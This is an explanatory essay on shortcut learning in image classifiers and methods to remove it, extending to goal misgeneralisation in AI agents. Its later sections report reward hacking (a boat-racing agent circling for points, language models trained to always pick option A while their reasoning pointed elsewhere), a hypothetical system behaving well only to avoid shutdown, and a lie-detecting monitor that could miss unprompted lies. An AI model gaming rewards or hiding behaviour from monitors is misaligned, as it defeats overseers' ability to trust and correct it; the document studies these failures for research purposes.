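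The next step is to use clustered heatmaps, counterfactuals, captions of the errors and WASP to look for shortcuts that nobody has suggested. Any shortcut they find is only suspected until an edit confirms it, and finding none would not prove that the classifier is sound.

The last test is also the most expensive, because someone has to sail to another coast and take new photographs. A low score there would show that the classifier does not work well on the new coast, but not why. A high score would show that it works on that coast in that season, but it might still be using the sky, since the 80% classifier would also score 90% there.

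## How well methods for removing shortcuts work

Methods for removing a shortcut are more dependable when the team knows what the shortcut is. A team that knows its whale classifier relies on clouds can take new photographs, edit the old ones or give more weight in training to photographs that don't fit the pattern. If it only suspects that something is wrong, it needs a method that works out what the shortcut might be.

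### New, cropped and edited photographs

The simplest remedy is to photograph more whales under clear skies and more empty water under clouds. Just 28 of each would change the classifier's answers. The collection would then have 475 cloudy whales and 53 clear-sky ones, with the numbers reversed for empty water, so clouds would multiply the odds of a whale by 475/53 = 8.96. The whale cue multiplies them by 9, so the classifier would always follow it, and accuracy on clear-sky whales would rise from 0% to 90%. But a clearly seen whale under a clear sky would get a probability of only just over 50%. Removing the influence of the clouds completely would take 450 new photographs of each kind.

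Cropping requires no new trips. The team could crop every photograph at the horizon, which would remove the clouds but leave their reflections and the flat grey light on the water. A network might also learn to use those. The team cannot crop every photograph to the animal, because half of them show no animal, and a program that could find the whale would already have solved the task.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water scenes, and then tested it with the scenes replaced by plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. The researchers did not retrain the network, so it had already learned to recognise the birds quite well. They had an exact outline of every bird, but a whale-watching team would have to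 draw the outlines of its whales.

### Tennis rackets without players

With outlines, a team can also move objects between photographs. Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) did this in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which people have outlined the objects. When a photograph contained a tennis racket, a network trained on COCO detected it 86.6% of the time if a person was also present, but only 41.2% of the time if not. A racket without a player may be harder to see, so the researchers also covered the people in photographs that contained both. This changed the network's answer about the racket 63% of the time.

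They ran the same test on about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the network's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. In some of these pairs, the network treated one object as evidence that the other was absent. For example, it treated a cat as evidence that there was no tie in the picture.

The repair method SPIRE adds edited photographs until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It also tries to prevent the editing from becoming a new shortcut. If the whale team only cleared the skies behind whales, every edited photograph would show a whale, and the classifier could learn to detect the editing. SPIRE would instead make 450 photographs of whales under clear skies, half by removing clouds and half by pasting whales into clear-sky photographs of empty water. It would also make 450 cloudy photographs of empty water, half by painting out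 whales and half by adding clouds. Each of the four groups would then have 475 photographs, and half of all the edited photographs would show a whale. This prevents a new shortcut only if the different kinds of editing leave similar traces.

Plumb and colleagues measured the results by average precision, which is 100 if a network ranks every photograph with the object above every photograph without it. In the balanced mixture, the shortcut gives no information about the label.

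| Task | Original mixture, before and after | Balanced mixture, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Runway or street, with aeroplanes as the shortcut | 95.0, 92.8 | 48.9, 83.2 |
| Tennis racket, with people as the shortcut | 93.9, 92.9 | 79.9, 80.5 |
| All 29 pairs in COCO at once | 64.1, 63.7 | 46.2, 47.3 |

The method nearly solved the runway problem but hardly improved racket detection, where the gain of 0.6 was smaller than the usual variation between runs. However, the gap between photographs with and without people shrank by 31% on average. Plumb and colleagues also tested the COCO network on a collection of objects in unusual settings, where its average precision rose from 38.9 to 41.3. Editing helped in all three tasks, but only modestly in a large, varied collection.

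### Giving the exceptions more weight

Reweighting keeps the same photographs but makes some of them count more in training. If each photograph in the two groups of 25 counts 19 times, these groups count as much as the two groups of 475. Clouds are then equally common with and without whales, so the classifier's weight on clouds falls from 2.94 to ln 1 = 0. The classifier uses only the whale cue, which is right 90% of the time in every group.

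| Weight of each exception | Weight of the clouds | Probability of "whale" for a clearly seen whale under a clear sky | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy on the original mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 32% | 0% | 95% |
| 3 | 1.85 | 59% | 90% | 90% |
| 19 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Accuracy on the original collection falls from 95% to 90% because the classifier no longer uses a cue that worked there. On the coast where clouds and whales are unrelated, accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. The weights do not have to be exact, since any weight above 2.11 makes the whale cue outweigh the clouds. A weight above 171 would overcorrect and train the classifier to use clear skies as a cue.

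The drawback is that half of the total weight now falls on 50 photographs. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the 1,000 photographs give estimates only about as precise as 190 equally weighted ones. Coincidences in those 50 photographs also have more influence on the classifier. If five of the 25 clear-sky whale photographs happen to include a fishing boat, they count as 95 of 950 whale photographs, and the classifier may learn the boat as a new shortcut. The extra weight also has little effect if a large network memorises the 50 exceptions.

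### Minimising the largest group loss

Reweighting fixes the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts them during training, according to which group is doing worst. It looks for the network weights θ that

minimise maxᵍ Lᵍ(θ),

where Lᵍ(θ) is the average loss on the training photographs in group g. In the whale example, standard training produces an average log-loss of 0.12, but the loss is 0.04 in the two large groups and 1.54 in the two small ones. Group DRO would accept an average of 0.33 in order to reduce the largest loss to 0.33. It does this by ignoring the clouds, which is the same solution as weighting the exceptions 19 times.

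Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced Waterbirds, also developed a practical way to train such a network. The program keeps a weight for each group, multiplies it by an exponential of the group's loss, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Each photograph changes the network in proportion to its group's weight. This takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes.

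The method works poorly if the network can memorise its training set, because the loss is then close to zero even in the worst group. The researchers prevented this by strongly penalising large weights or stopping training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Settings | Standard training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
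| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Best settings found in a wider search | 63.7% | 91.4% |

Small groups are also easier to memorise than large ones, so a low training loss is a less reliable sign that the model will do well on new photographs from them. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of photographs in the group and C is a constant that they tuned. The best value they found, C = 2, added 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 to that of the largest group. With the strong penalty, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

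Plain reweighting, tuned the same way, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. This was 24 points above standard training, compared with 28 for group DRO. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving the rare groups more weight, and continually adjusting the weights added a little more.

### Retraining only the last layer

The final layer of a network combines the features that the earlier layers extract. In the whale example, it gives the clouds a weight of 2.94 and the whale cue a weight of 2.20. If the earlier layers already detect whales well enough, replacing these weights may be all that is needed to remove the shortcut.

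Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of this idea deep feature reweighting. Engineers first train a network in the standard way. They then keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new final layer to a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group. Fitting the new layer is an ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes, even for a large network.

The method depends on the network having learned the core feature. On Waterbirds, the network learned it even when every waterbird in the training set was on water and every landbird on land. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% with background scenes present, but 94% on plain grey. However, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, where it could have learned about birds.

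Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognize in the bottom half, following the experiments on simplicity bias. When the digit always matched the label, the networks used only the digit and scored 0% on their worst group. Training a new final layer still recovered the harder feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing. When it was a car or truck, recovery was reliable only if the digit didn't match the label in at least 1% of the training pictures. A shortcut can therefore hide what a network has learned, but if it is much easier to learn than the core feature, it can also keep the network from learning that feature properly.

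A related approach is to delete the shortcut from the network's features. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found that this is not simple even when the shortcut is known. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, fitted only a final layer to Waterbirds, and got a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%. Keeping only the 100 neurons that responded most to the bird rather than the background raised this to 67.7%. Individual neurons often responded to both, so they trained a program to separate the features into a bird part, a background part and a remainder. Using the leading components of the bird part gave 81.7%, about the same as a final layer fitted to balanced photographs.

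### Using a first network's mistakes

All the methods described so far need someone to say which photographs are exceptions. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes a way to find them automatically. Engineers train a first network in the standard way, with limits that keep it from memorising the photographs, and list the training photographs it gets wrong. They then train a second network, giving these photographs more weight.

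If the first whale classifier follows the clouds, its mistakes are the 50 exceptions, and giving them a weight of 19 removes the shortcut even if nobody has noticed the clouds. If the first classifier has memorised the collection, it makes no mistakes, so there is nothing to reweight. The worst case is a first classifier that follows the whale cue, because its mistakes are 100 photographs of hard-to-see whales and misleading waves. Giving each a weight of 9 would cancel the whale cue, since 100 × 9 equals the 900 photographs the classifier gets right. The second classifier would then rely on the clouds.

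The settings of the first network therefore matter a great deal, and engineers usually choose them by checking worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which requires group labels for the validation photographs. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes both *Just Train Twice* and last-layer retraining as methods that need such labels. Someone who knows about the clouds could sort a few hundred photographs by sky in an hour, but nobody can make the labels without knowing what the shortcut is.

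*SAGE* (2026) compares several methods on Waterbirds by the labels they need. LfF trains two networks together and assumes that whatever the first one learns early is the shortcut.

| Method | Group labels needed | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | Validation photographs, also used for training | 92.9% | 93.3% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation photographs | 89.9% | 92.0% |
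| LfF | Validation photographs, for choosing settings | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% | 93.8% |

DISC came close to group DRO on Waterbirds without using any group labels. But researchers have been developing methods on Waterbirds since 2019 and know what its shortcut is, so this result is weaker evidence of how well DISC would work on a shortcut that nobody has identified.

*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes a harder version of the test, in which the training set has no exceptions to the shortcut. Standard training scored 64.9% on the worst group in the usual version and 46.4% in the harder one, while LfF scored 79.1% and 61.5%. LfF's advantage was about the same in both versions, so it cannot come only from finding the exceptions. However, 61.5% is still a poor result for a classifier with two possible answers.

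### Comparing several sources

Invariant risk minimisation, introduced with the coloured digits, uses differences between sources instead of group labels. It is meant to find features for which the same final layer is best in every source.

In the earlier example of two boats, clouds matched the label 95% of the time on one and 65% on the other. The best weight for clouds is therefore 2.94 on the first boat and ln(65/35) = 0.62 on the second, so no single final layer that uses clouds is best for both. The whale cue is equally reliable on both boats, so its best weight is 2.20 on each. The method should therefore keep the whale cue and drop the clouds.

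The method needs a record of which boat each photograph was taken from, and memorisation is a problem here too. A network that fits every training photograph has almost no error on the photographs from either boat, so its final layer is nearly optimal for both sets, whichever features it uses.

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed, a software library for comparing methods meant to work on data from new sources. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024), Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun say DomainBed showed that standard training can be surprisingly robust if researchers tune it well enough. Darbinyan and colleagues cite DomainBed and a second benchmark, and conclude that no method for learning shortcut-free features consistently beats standard training. The methods they list include invariant risk minimisation.

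This suggests that some earlier gains came from comparing a carefully tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one. It doesn't refute the principle, which gives the right answer for the two boats. DomainBed covers many kinds of difference between sources, and a method against shortcuts can't help much when shortcuts aren't causing the errors.

### Learning rival rules and asking which is meant

Reweighting and retraining rely on exceptions to the shortcut, and there are none if every whale in the collection is under clouds. A program can still look for more than one rule that fits the photographs and let a person choose between them.

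One approach is to train two classifiers that agree on the labelled photographs but disagree on new, unlabelled ones. On photographs from the new coast, a whale detector and a cloud detector would disagree about half the time. The team could then choose between them by labelling a single photograph on which they disagree, such as one of a whale under a clear sky. However, the method needs new photographs in which whales and clouds don't always appear together, and it doesn't guarantee that either classifier will learn to detect whales. One might detect clouds and the other the height of the waves.

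Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, used this approach to re-create the tank story. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and of forests on dark days, and trained a version of CLIP to tell them apart. It separated the training pictures perfectly but failed on a more varied set of unlabelled pictures, because it had learned to use brightness.

Their program then produced a second rule that also fitted the original labels. The researchers compared the rules by looking at the pictures that the two classified most differently. The two most extreme examples were enough to show that the first rule relied on brightness and the second on tanks. The researchers report that the second rule sorted the unlabelled pictures correctly.

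The demonstration shows that the failure in the legend is easy to produce on purpose with a modern network. It is weaker evidence that the remedy works, because Leask and colleagues give no accuracy figures and illustrate the results with sets of 30 pictures. When a reader asked how the program worked, the reply referred to an earlier series of posts and a forthcoming paper.

### When there are two shortcuts

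In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested what happens when a collection contains two shortcuts. A network trained on their collection, UrbanCars, has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each car stands in front of a city or country scene, with an object such as a fire hydrant or a cow beside it. The scene and the object each match the car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so neither matches in only 0.25% of them.

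The table gives accuracy on an ordinary mixture of pictures and on pictures where one or both shortcuts are misleading. Last Layer Ensemble is the researchers' own method.

| Training | Ordinary mixture | Scene misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO, labels for scene and object | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
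| Group DRO, labels for scene only | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO, labels for object only | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| *Just Train Twice*, first network trained for one pass | 95.9% | 87.8% | 82.6% | 55.8% |
| *Just Train Twice*, first network trained for two passes | 94.6% | 71.3% | 89.3% | 42.5% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

Group DRO with labels for the scene only made the network better on misleading scenes but much worse on misleading objects. Labels for the object only had the opposite effect. The results for *Just Train Twice* depended on how long the first network had trained. After one pass, the first network mostly followed the scene, so its mistakes exposed that shortcut. After two passes, it relied more on the object, and the second network became worse on misleading scenes.

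Li, Evtimov and colleagues conclude that removing one shortcut amplifies the other, but the log-odds calculation suggests that accuracy could also drop without any amplification. Suppose the car itself provides a cue that is right 90% of the time, with a weight of 2.20, while the scene and the object each have a weight of 2.94. When only the object is misleading, the scene cancels it and the car cue determines the answer, so accuracy is 90%. If training removes the scene's weight, the object outweighs the car and accuracy falls to 0%, although the object's weight has not changed. The measured drop could come from losing the scene's opposing weight, from a greater reliance on the object, or from both. In any case, it is a problem for users, because a repair that looks successful can make the classifier less accurate on some photographs.

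The repairs with incomplete labels still raised accuracy from 28.4% to about 40% in the worst group, where both cues were misleading. Someone who looked only at that group would have seen an improvement and missed the new errors in the other groups.

### A watermark in ImageNet

The same researchers found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently the name of a carton factory or someone who works there. None of the test photographs of cartons has this watermark, and a standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of them, compared with 76% of all test photographs.

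When the researchers added a similar watermark to every test photograph, the network's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Some of this drop probably occurred because the writing covered the middle of the picture. The average probability that the network gave to "carton" rose by less than 8 points, so most of the newly misclassified photographs seem to have received other wrong labels. The result for cartons is clearer, because the watermark raised accuracy on them by 40 points. The overall accuracy of CLIP models fell by only 4 to 5 points, but they also recognised cartons better with the watermark.

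Training the final layer on photographs with random watermarks reduced the overall drop from 25.4 points to 5.8, but hardly changed the network's dependence on backgrounds or texture. Repainting the training photographs to discourage the use of texture slightly increased the benefit of the watermark for cartons, from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has only 50 test photographs per category, so this difference amounts to three photographs. The evidence that fixing one shortcut worsens another is much stronger for UrbanCars than for ImageNet.

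Last Layer Ensemble reduces such conflicts by training a separate final layer for each kind of edited picture, such as pictures with new backgrounds or new textures. Another layer estimates which kind of change a new picture resembles and weights the other layers accordingly. The method did well on UrbanCars and cut the overall watermark drop in ImageNet to 6.2 points. It doesn't need labels for individual photographs, but the user has to list the shortcuts in advance and know how to edit each of them.

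### Tests with a thousand photographs

Most published tests have hundreds of exceptions in the training or validation photographs. The 2026 comparison by Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, is much closer to the whale example. Most of its collections have 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. In the versions in the first four rows below, the shortcut matches the label 98% of the time, so each rare group has eight training pictures and two validation pictures. The last collection contains a natural shortcut, and its smallest group has 93 training pictures.

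The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Except for the last method, the researchers supplied the correct group labels.

| Task and shortcut | Before | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO | Counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 1.8 | 4.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling faces, strength of a watermark | 7.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond hair, sex | 38.2 | 35.8 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
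| Cancer in tissue, colour cast of the hospital | 9.2 | 23.0 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Stage of ovarian follicles, their size | 48.1 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Last-layer retraining, the best method in the Waterbirds comparison, did little here except on the follicles. Delzer and Bender explain that the method works best with photographs the network has not seen, but they had none to spare and reused the training pictures. In most cases the network had already memorised these, so the new final layer had almost no error left to learn from. The whale team would face the same choice with its 50 exceptions, since any it sets aside for the last layer can't be used to train the rest of the network.

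The counterfactual method did best overall. A program makes a visual counterfactual of each picture, and a teacher labels it. If clearing the sky in a photograph of a whale under clouds changed the classifier's answer to "no whale", the teacher would still label the edited picture "whale", and it would join the training set as a new clear-sky whale. This can work even if the collection has no exceptions, such as whales under clear skies. In the experiments, however, the teacher was a network standing in for a human expert. It had been trained on a balanced version of the same data, which gave this method information that the others did not have.

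Delzer and Bender also tried to get the group labels automatically, using the heatmap clustering that had found the horse watermark. They got usable labels for only five of nine collections, and this took a lot of manual work. In one tissue collection, the clustering picked out a black bar on a few pictures instead of the colour associated with the hospital. The bar may be a second shortcut, but finding it didn't help remove the first.

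Choosing the settings was also unreliable. With only two validation pictures in a rare group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right 60% of the time on that group would score 100% in 36% of trials.

### Choosing between methods

The best method varies from one published test to another, which makes it hard for a team to choose one by its results. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun compared published results for 22 methods and found that the best one on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++, another collection of photographs with varying backgrounds.

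Evaluations of methods for removing shortcuts disagree partly because their benchmarks measure different things. One study measured how much of a benchmark's difficulty comes from the shortcut. It trained one network in the standard way and another with reweighting, then compared how well each predicted the labels of the worst group. Reweighting helped a lot on Waterbirds and CelebA but made predictions worse on NICO++. This suggests that little of NICO++'s difficulty comes from the shortcut, so a method designed to remove shortcuts can't help much there.

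Bell and colleagues suggest that a team make the same measurement on its own photographs and use the method that did best on the most similar benchmark. In five of the eight cases they tested, this beat the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average, often by only a point or two. The methods that did well most consistently were among the simplest, including reweighting, showing the rare groups more often in training, and group DRO. To use any of these, a team has to know which photographs are the exceptions.

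## Whether the example carries over to the goals of AI systems

To reweight or retrain a classifier, a team has to know which examples are the exceptions. These are easy to identify with clouds, but harder when the system is supposed to learn what its makers want it to achieve. Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the tank story since 2006 to argue that a mistake of this kind in a very capable system could be catastrophic.

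### The tank story as an argument

Yudkowsky was criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build this recognition into more intelligent machines as their values. In *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky objected that the training examples would fit more than one concept. A program trained on smiles, frowns, cats and boats might learn a concept of "smile" that includes tiny molecular smiley faces. He argued that nobody would notice the error until the machine was powerful enough to fill the galaxy with them.

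The essay supports this with a count. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A rule assigns one of two labels to every picture, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled photograph eliminates half of the remaining rules. After 100 photographs, a vast number of rules still fit, and exactly half of them label any given new picture "tank". The label a new picture gets therefore depends on which rules the training procedure favours, which is called its inductive bias.

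The count shows that inductive bias matters, but not that the bias is bad. It applies equally to held-out photographs from the same collection, and networks often classify those very well. The experiments in which networks relied on an easy feature rather than the intended one are better evidence for Yudkowsky's worry.

Yudkowsky also makes the statistical point that success in testing guarantees later success only if the later cases come from the same source. An Alignment Forum entry, *context disaster*, compares this to drawing from a barrel, which gives a guarantee about that barrel only. But the draws are still some evidence about a second barrel if it is similar. Likewise, good behaviour in testing is some evidence about behaviour elsewhere, and this evidence is stronger the more alike the conditions are.

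### Telling pictures apart and sorting them

In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple networks can learn that difference.

In his email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Yudkowsky agrees that the machine could tell the pictures apart. Any computer can check whether two pictures have different pixels. Deciding which pictures belong under the same label takes a rule that the pictures do not contain. If the army had wanted to detect cloudy days, for example, it could have used the same photographs with the same labels, and a network that learned to detect tanks would have failed. Yudkowsky concluded that a network the size of a planet would have failed in the same way on the same examples.

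This answers the objection that the argument contradicts itself. The whale classifier could have used a cue from the whales, but it still sorted the photographs by the sky. The planet-sized network, however, has only the photographs to learn from. A system that also knew what armies do could guess that the army was interested in tanks.

### An agent that follows the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states the problem more exactly. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system in a new situation still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The feedback during training was correct, and the system's behaviour there fitted both goals. A "goal" here is a task that the behaviour performs well, so the definition does not require the system to want anything or to represent the goal internally. A system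 counts as having an ability if a little extra tuning would bring it out.

Their main example is an agent, a program that chooses actions, in a simulated landscape with obstacles. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning, which uses rewards and penalties instead of labelled examples. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each time and that it did not know at the start. It received a reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a penalty for a wrong one, and it could observe both. In training, a partner sometimes visited the spheres in the right order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone.

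The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it, collected one penalty after another and scored far worse than an agent moving at random. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The researchers class this second failure as a loss of ability rather than goal misgeneralisation.

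| | Whale classifier | Sphere agent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended rule or goal | Detect whales | Visit the spheres in the right order |
| Shortcut | Detect clouds | Follow the partner |
| How often the shortcut works in training | 95% of photographs | Whenever the partner is present |
| Change of conditions | Clouds unrelated to whales | Partner takes a wrong order |
| Result | Same as a coin toss | Worse than moving at random |
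| Sign of trouble available to the system | None | Penalties |

Both failures happened because the training feedback did little or nothing to discourage the shortcut. The agent scored below random because its partner was reliably wrong. The networks trained on coloured digits also did worse than chance once the experimenters had reversed the link between colour and label, so such scores are not specific to goals.

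However, the agent still avoids obstacles and moves efficiently, and it uses these skills to reach the wrong spheres. It also continues despite penalties that it can observe. Its engineers had given it the extra task of predicting the partner's position, which may have contributed to this behavior by making the partner an especially available feature.

Shah and colleagues also count image classifiers as examples, including the one that detected snow instead of wolves. A rule that only detects clouds would not meet the definition, because it has no ability to detect whales. A network trained on Waterbirds fits better, since engineers can retrain its final layer in minutes, after which it classifies most of the rare group correctly.

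Experiments with a game called CoinRun suggest that a little variety in training can be enough to prevent the problem. Researchers first trained an agent with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. It scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so it was probably hitting coins by accident. After training with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, the agent collected coins wherever they were. Most of these examples were designed to produce the failure, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they are weak evidence of how likely it is in practice.

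### How rare exceptions leave room for the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows when standard training can allow a system to learn the wrong goal. In the paper's example, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner of a maze, so "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" lead to the same behaviour in most mazes.

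Suppose the score in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and the goals differ in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, this mouse is an acceptable result. If the goals differ in 90% of the mazes it meets in use, and it loses more than 0.8 in each of those by going to the corner, its average loss is more than 0.72. The theorem shows that a mouse with the wrong goal can meet the training standard, but not that training will produce one.

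Their remedy uses regret, the difference between the system's score in a maze and the best possible score there. A second program keeps choosing the mazes with the greatest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program will choose mazes where the cheese is not in the corner. This resembles group DRO but does not require labeled groups. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a system that comes close to optimizing this objective also scores close to the best possible on any mixture of the available mazes. In their experiments, current methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but sometimes still produced the wrong goal.

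The proof assumes that the program can create mazes in which the goals differ and that the reward is correct in those mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals produce the same behaviour throughout training, the resulting agent may later pursue the wrong one.

### Whether the failure shows itself in time

Gwern argues in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that biased photo collections are a real problem but that the tank story exaggerates it. Engineers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training pictures. They often start from networks trained on a thousand categories, and a trick such as measuring brightness would not work for many of these. Gwern adds that the problem tends to be self-limiting, because the errors of a system in continuous use become new training examples.

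This correction works only if someone finds the errors. Suppose the whale team takes 1,000 photographs on the new coast, where half of each class is cloudy, but checks only those that the classifier labels "whale", which are the 500 cloudy ones, 250 with a whale and 250 without. Adding these to the original collection gives 750 photographs in each class. Clear skies still appear in only 25 of the whale photographs and 475 of the others, so a clear sky still subtracts 2.94 from the log-odds and outweighs the whale cue. Retraining removes most of the false alarms, but the classifier still misses every whale under a clear sky. If the team had checked all 1,000 photographs, retraining would have fixed both problems.

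Programs that check the behaviour of other AI systems could have the same fault. Suppose developers train a lie detector on lies they had told a model to tell and on honest answers from ordinary conversations. The detector might learn to recognise traces of the instruction. It would then do well on held-out examples but miss lies that nobody had asked for, and the developers would have no reason to look for them.

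Some errors also do serious harm the first time they occur. Gwern's own list of examples includes the Russian anti-tank dogs of the Second World War. Their handlers had trained them on Russian tanks, so in battle they ran to Russian tanks instead of German ones, apparently because they recognised the fuel. The dogs could still find tanks, and the flaw was obvious immediately, but they were already in battle.

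A system can also cause the change in conditions itself. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields gave no reward but destroyed monsters on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which left less time for apples. Longer training episodes solved the problem because they included periods without monsters.

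A more worrying possibility is a system that behaves well because it knows its makers would otherwise shut it down. Shah and colleagues describe such a system hypothetically, but their experiments do not demonstrate one. The cloud rule is not a precedent either, because it fails on any photograph of a whale under a clear sky, whether or not the photograph is part of a test.

### When the objective itself is wrong

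Gwern is more worried about systems that successfully learn a badly chosen objective. One example is a program for a boat-racing game that received points for hitting targets and went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. More data would not help here, and a better algorithm would only collect points more efficiently. Yudkowsky similarly argues in his essay that even a machine with a perfect concept of a human smile might force people's faces into permanent smiles.

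The distinction matters because more varied training can correct a goal that merely happened to fit the rewards, but a wrong reward has to be replaced. It can be hard to tell which problem a system has. InstructGPT, an early language model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store, although OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to be informative in all cases. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the ratings may have rewarded such advice.

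Gwern thinks badly chosen objectives are far more common than serious bias in the data, and supports this with a long list of anecdotes rather than a count. The tank story is a poor example of a badly chosen objective because its labels were correct.

### Whether broad training supplies the right concept

Yudkowsky's smile detector learns its concept from a few labelled examples. Current language models first learn from enormous amounts of text, and they can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. Some critics of the essay conclude that much of the difficulty has disappeared, since training only has to select a concept the model already has. The Waterbirds networks only partly support this conclusion, because they had learned to recognise the birds but often classified images by the background anyway.

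In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) found the same thing in language models. They turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into questions with four options and used reinforcement learning to train models to write out their reasoning and then choose an option. In one version of the training set, the correct answer was always A. Every reward was correct, but always choosing A earned as much reward as solving the problems.

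They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, scored about 67% after training with shuffled options. After training with the answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The model often solved the problem and then chose the wrong option. The researchers measured this in two ways. A program checked whether the reasoning ended in the correct number, and another language model judged whether the reasoning supported the correct answer. The table gives the share of all test problems in which the model reasoned soundly but chose the wrong option.

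| Model | Shuffled training: number check | Shuffled training: judge | Always A: number check | Always A: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.2% | 11% | 29% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | 6% | 19% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2% | 4% | 4% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.5% | 2% | 16% | 29% |

The two measures differ too much to give an exact rate, but both rise sharply in three of the five models. The two larger Qwen models mostly resisted the shortcut, which supports the view that more capable models use the concepts they have. But size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Llama 3.1-8B is slightly larger than the 7B model that resisted, and its accuracy still fell from 82% to 31%. All five models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the planted shortcut had no exceptions and was about as easy to learn as a shortcut can be.

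The tendency to choose A also spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to choose between a harmful act and honest work, and sampled its answer 50 times with the options in each order. It chose the harmful act 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. They tested only one question, but the reversal shows that the model was choosing by position and had not acquired a preference for harm.

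Another 200 training steps with shuffled options brought some models close to normal on the mathematics problems. But two of the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects, such as biology and management. A developer who repeated only the mathematics test could overestimate how much of the shortcut the extra training had removed.
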